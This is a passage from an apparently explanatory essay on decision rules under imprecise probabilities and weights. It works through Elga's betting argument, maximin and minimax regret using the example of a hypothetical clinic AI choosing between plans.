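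A third approach is to follow a plan, or to judge whole sequences of choices. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. The rain bet offers her the same money whether she has just refused the dry bet or never heard of it, so she should be equally free to refuse it in either case. A rule against breaking plans would need further justification. For an AI, the justification is that a developer choosing a rule in advance can compare everything each rule would lead the AI to do. A rule that accepts both proposals leaves the clinic 5 points better off on each criterion than a rule that refuses both. That is a good reason to adopt it, even if Sally has no such reason when she is offered the second bet.

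Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets. In a passage Elga quotes, Levi denies that anyone is obliged to use the same probability in both decisions. In *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, Roberts (2013) argues that Elga's argument fails if imprecise probabilities are a form of vagueness.

**Looking ahead.** *Unsharp sharpness* (Sahlin and Weirich) defends maximin against the argument. *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* (Mahtani 2016) explains how this defence works when a person knows that they will be offered both bets and will follow maximin throughout. The same reasoning applies to the clinic's two proposals. The table gives the worst total change in value over the range from 0.2 to 0.7.

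| | Accept the fairness proposal | Refuse the fairness proposal |
|---|---|---|
| After accepting the patients proposal | +5 | −2.5 |
| After refusing the patients proposal | −5 | 0 |

If the AI accepts the patients proposal, it will also accept the fairness proposal, because 5 is more than −2.5. If it refuses the patients proposal, it will also refuse the fairness proposal, because 0 is more than −5. At the start, it is therefore choosing between a gain of 5 and no gain, and it accepts both. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that maximin escapes the argument. A rule that permits either answer doesn't escape in this way, because it leaves the later choice open, so the AI can't predict what it will choose.

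Mahtani objects that people with imprecise probabilities will bet unstably, and so can't rely on predictions of their own choices. This is less of a problem for software that always applies the same written rule to the same inputs. Lack of foresight is a larger practical problem, because an AI that learns of the fairness proposal only after refusing the patients proposal will lose the gain unless it can reopen the earlier decision.

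### When a cautious rule reverses its own plan

Elga also faults maximin for sometimes requiring a person to pay to avoid relevant information. As far as Elga knows, Teddy Seidenfeld was the first to show this, in a 2004 paper comparing maximin with E-admissibility.

The same problem can arise at the clinic. Suppose plan F would send a new team to whichever of two buildings is ready first, and each is equally likely to be first. The team would score 100 on fairness and 0 on patients treated in the outlying building, and 0 on fairness and 100 on patients treated in the central one. Plan G scores 46 on both criteria. The AI chooses a plan now and can switch without penalty once it knows which building is ready.

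Before the news, plan F has an expected value of 50 at every weight, because

½(100w) + ½(100(1 − w)) = 50.

Before the AI learns which building will be ready first, maximin picks F over G, which is worth 46. Once it learns, F's worst case is only 20 (at w = 0.2) if the outlying building is first, or 30 (at w = 0.7) if the central building is, so maximin switches to G either way. An AI that foresaw this switch would give up almost 4 points to avoid learning which building is first, even if it could learn this without losing any points.

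The news would never harm someone who kept to one weight. At w = 0.2, it is worth 13 points, because they would switch to G only if the outlying building was ready. At w = 0.7, it is worth 8 points, and near w = 0.5 it is worth nothing. The news does harm under maximin because the rule uses a weight of 0.2 after one piece of news and 0.7 after the other, but a single weight for both cases before the news.

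The table compares everything the AI could do. Regret is relative to the best row at each weight.

| What the AI does | Value at w = 0.2 | Value at w = 0.7 | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps F whatever the news | 50 | 50 | **50** | **13** |
| Switches to G if the outlying building is ready | 63 | 38 | 38 | 20 |
| Switches to G if the central building is ready | 33 | 58 | 33 | 30 |
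| Switches to G either way | 46 | 46 | 46 | 17 |

Before the AI learns which building is ready, keeping F is the best policy under both maximin and minimax regret. But an AI using minimax regret also abandons F if it learns that the outlying building is ready, because F could then fall 26 points behind G, while G could fall only 24 points behind F. If the central building is ready, it keeps F. This plan raises the largest regret for the whole policy from 13 to 20. An AI that averages with a fixed prior doesn't reverse its plan here, because the news isn't evidence about the weight and so leaves the mean unchanged.

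E-admissibility doesn't force the reversal. Before the news, only F passes, because it beats G at every weight. Afterwards, both plans pass, so the AI may keep F and doesn't need to avoid the news. Troffaes notes that Seidenfeld used this comparison to argue against maximin in sequential problems. But E-admissibility also lets the AI switch to G after either piece of news, which would lose 4 points on average. To rule that out, the AI still has to commit to its original plan.

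**One weight or a new one each time.** The reversal disappears if the adversary may choose a new weight after the news. Plan F then has a worst-case average of (20 + 30)/2 = 25, so an AI using maximin picks G at the start and keeps it. The AI is consistent, but only because it is more pessimistic. If one weight applies throughout, it has given up 4 points for certain.

The right assumption depends on why there is a range of weights. If the director has one unknown weight, it stays the same whichever building is ready first. The AI should therefore assume a single weight for the whole policy, choose the policy in advance and carry it out. If a new director will take over before the news arrives, a new weight may apply, and the more pessimistic calculation has some justification. If the director has no settled trade-off, Levi's view permits a different weight at each step, but nothing requires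 the AI to assume the worst weight each time. It can still keep F, which the original comparison supported.

Even that comparison is controversial when the plans are incommensurable. F has the higher expected value at every weight, yet once the building is known, neither plan is better. The philosopher Caspar Hare described a similar choice, in which one action is certain to bring a slightly improved version of one of two outcomes that are on a par, and argued that we should take the improvement. Others object that the action isn't better in any particular state of the world, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports little consensus. Developers should know that an AI that compares expected values weight by weight in effect applies Hare's view.

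In the debate about probabilities, news about the world causes the trouble. With weights, the AI can also receive information about the trade-off itself, and a correct answer about the trade-off can't make either rule's guarantee worse. If a plan is worth at least 50 at every weight from 0.2 to 0.7, it is worth at least 50 on any part of that range, and its largest regret can't rise either. The AI can therefore ask the director about the trade-off at any stage without risking this kind of reversal, but it should decide how it will respond to other news before that news arrives.
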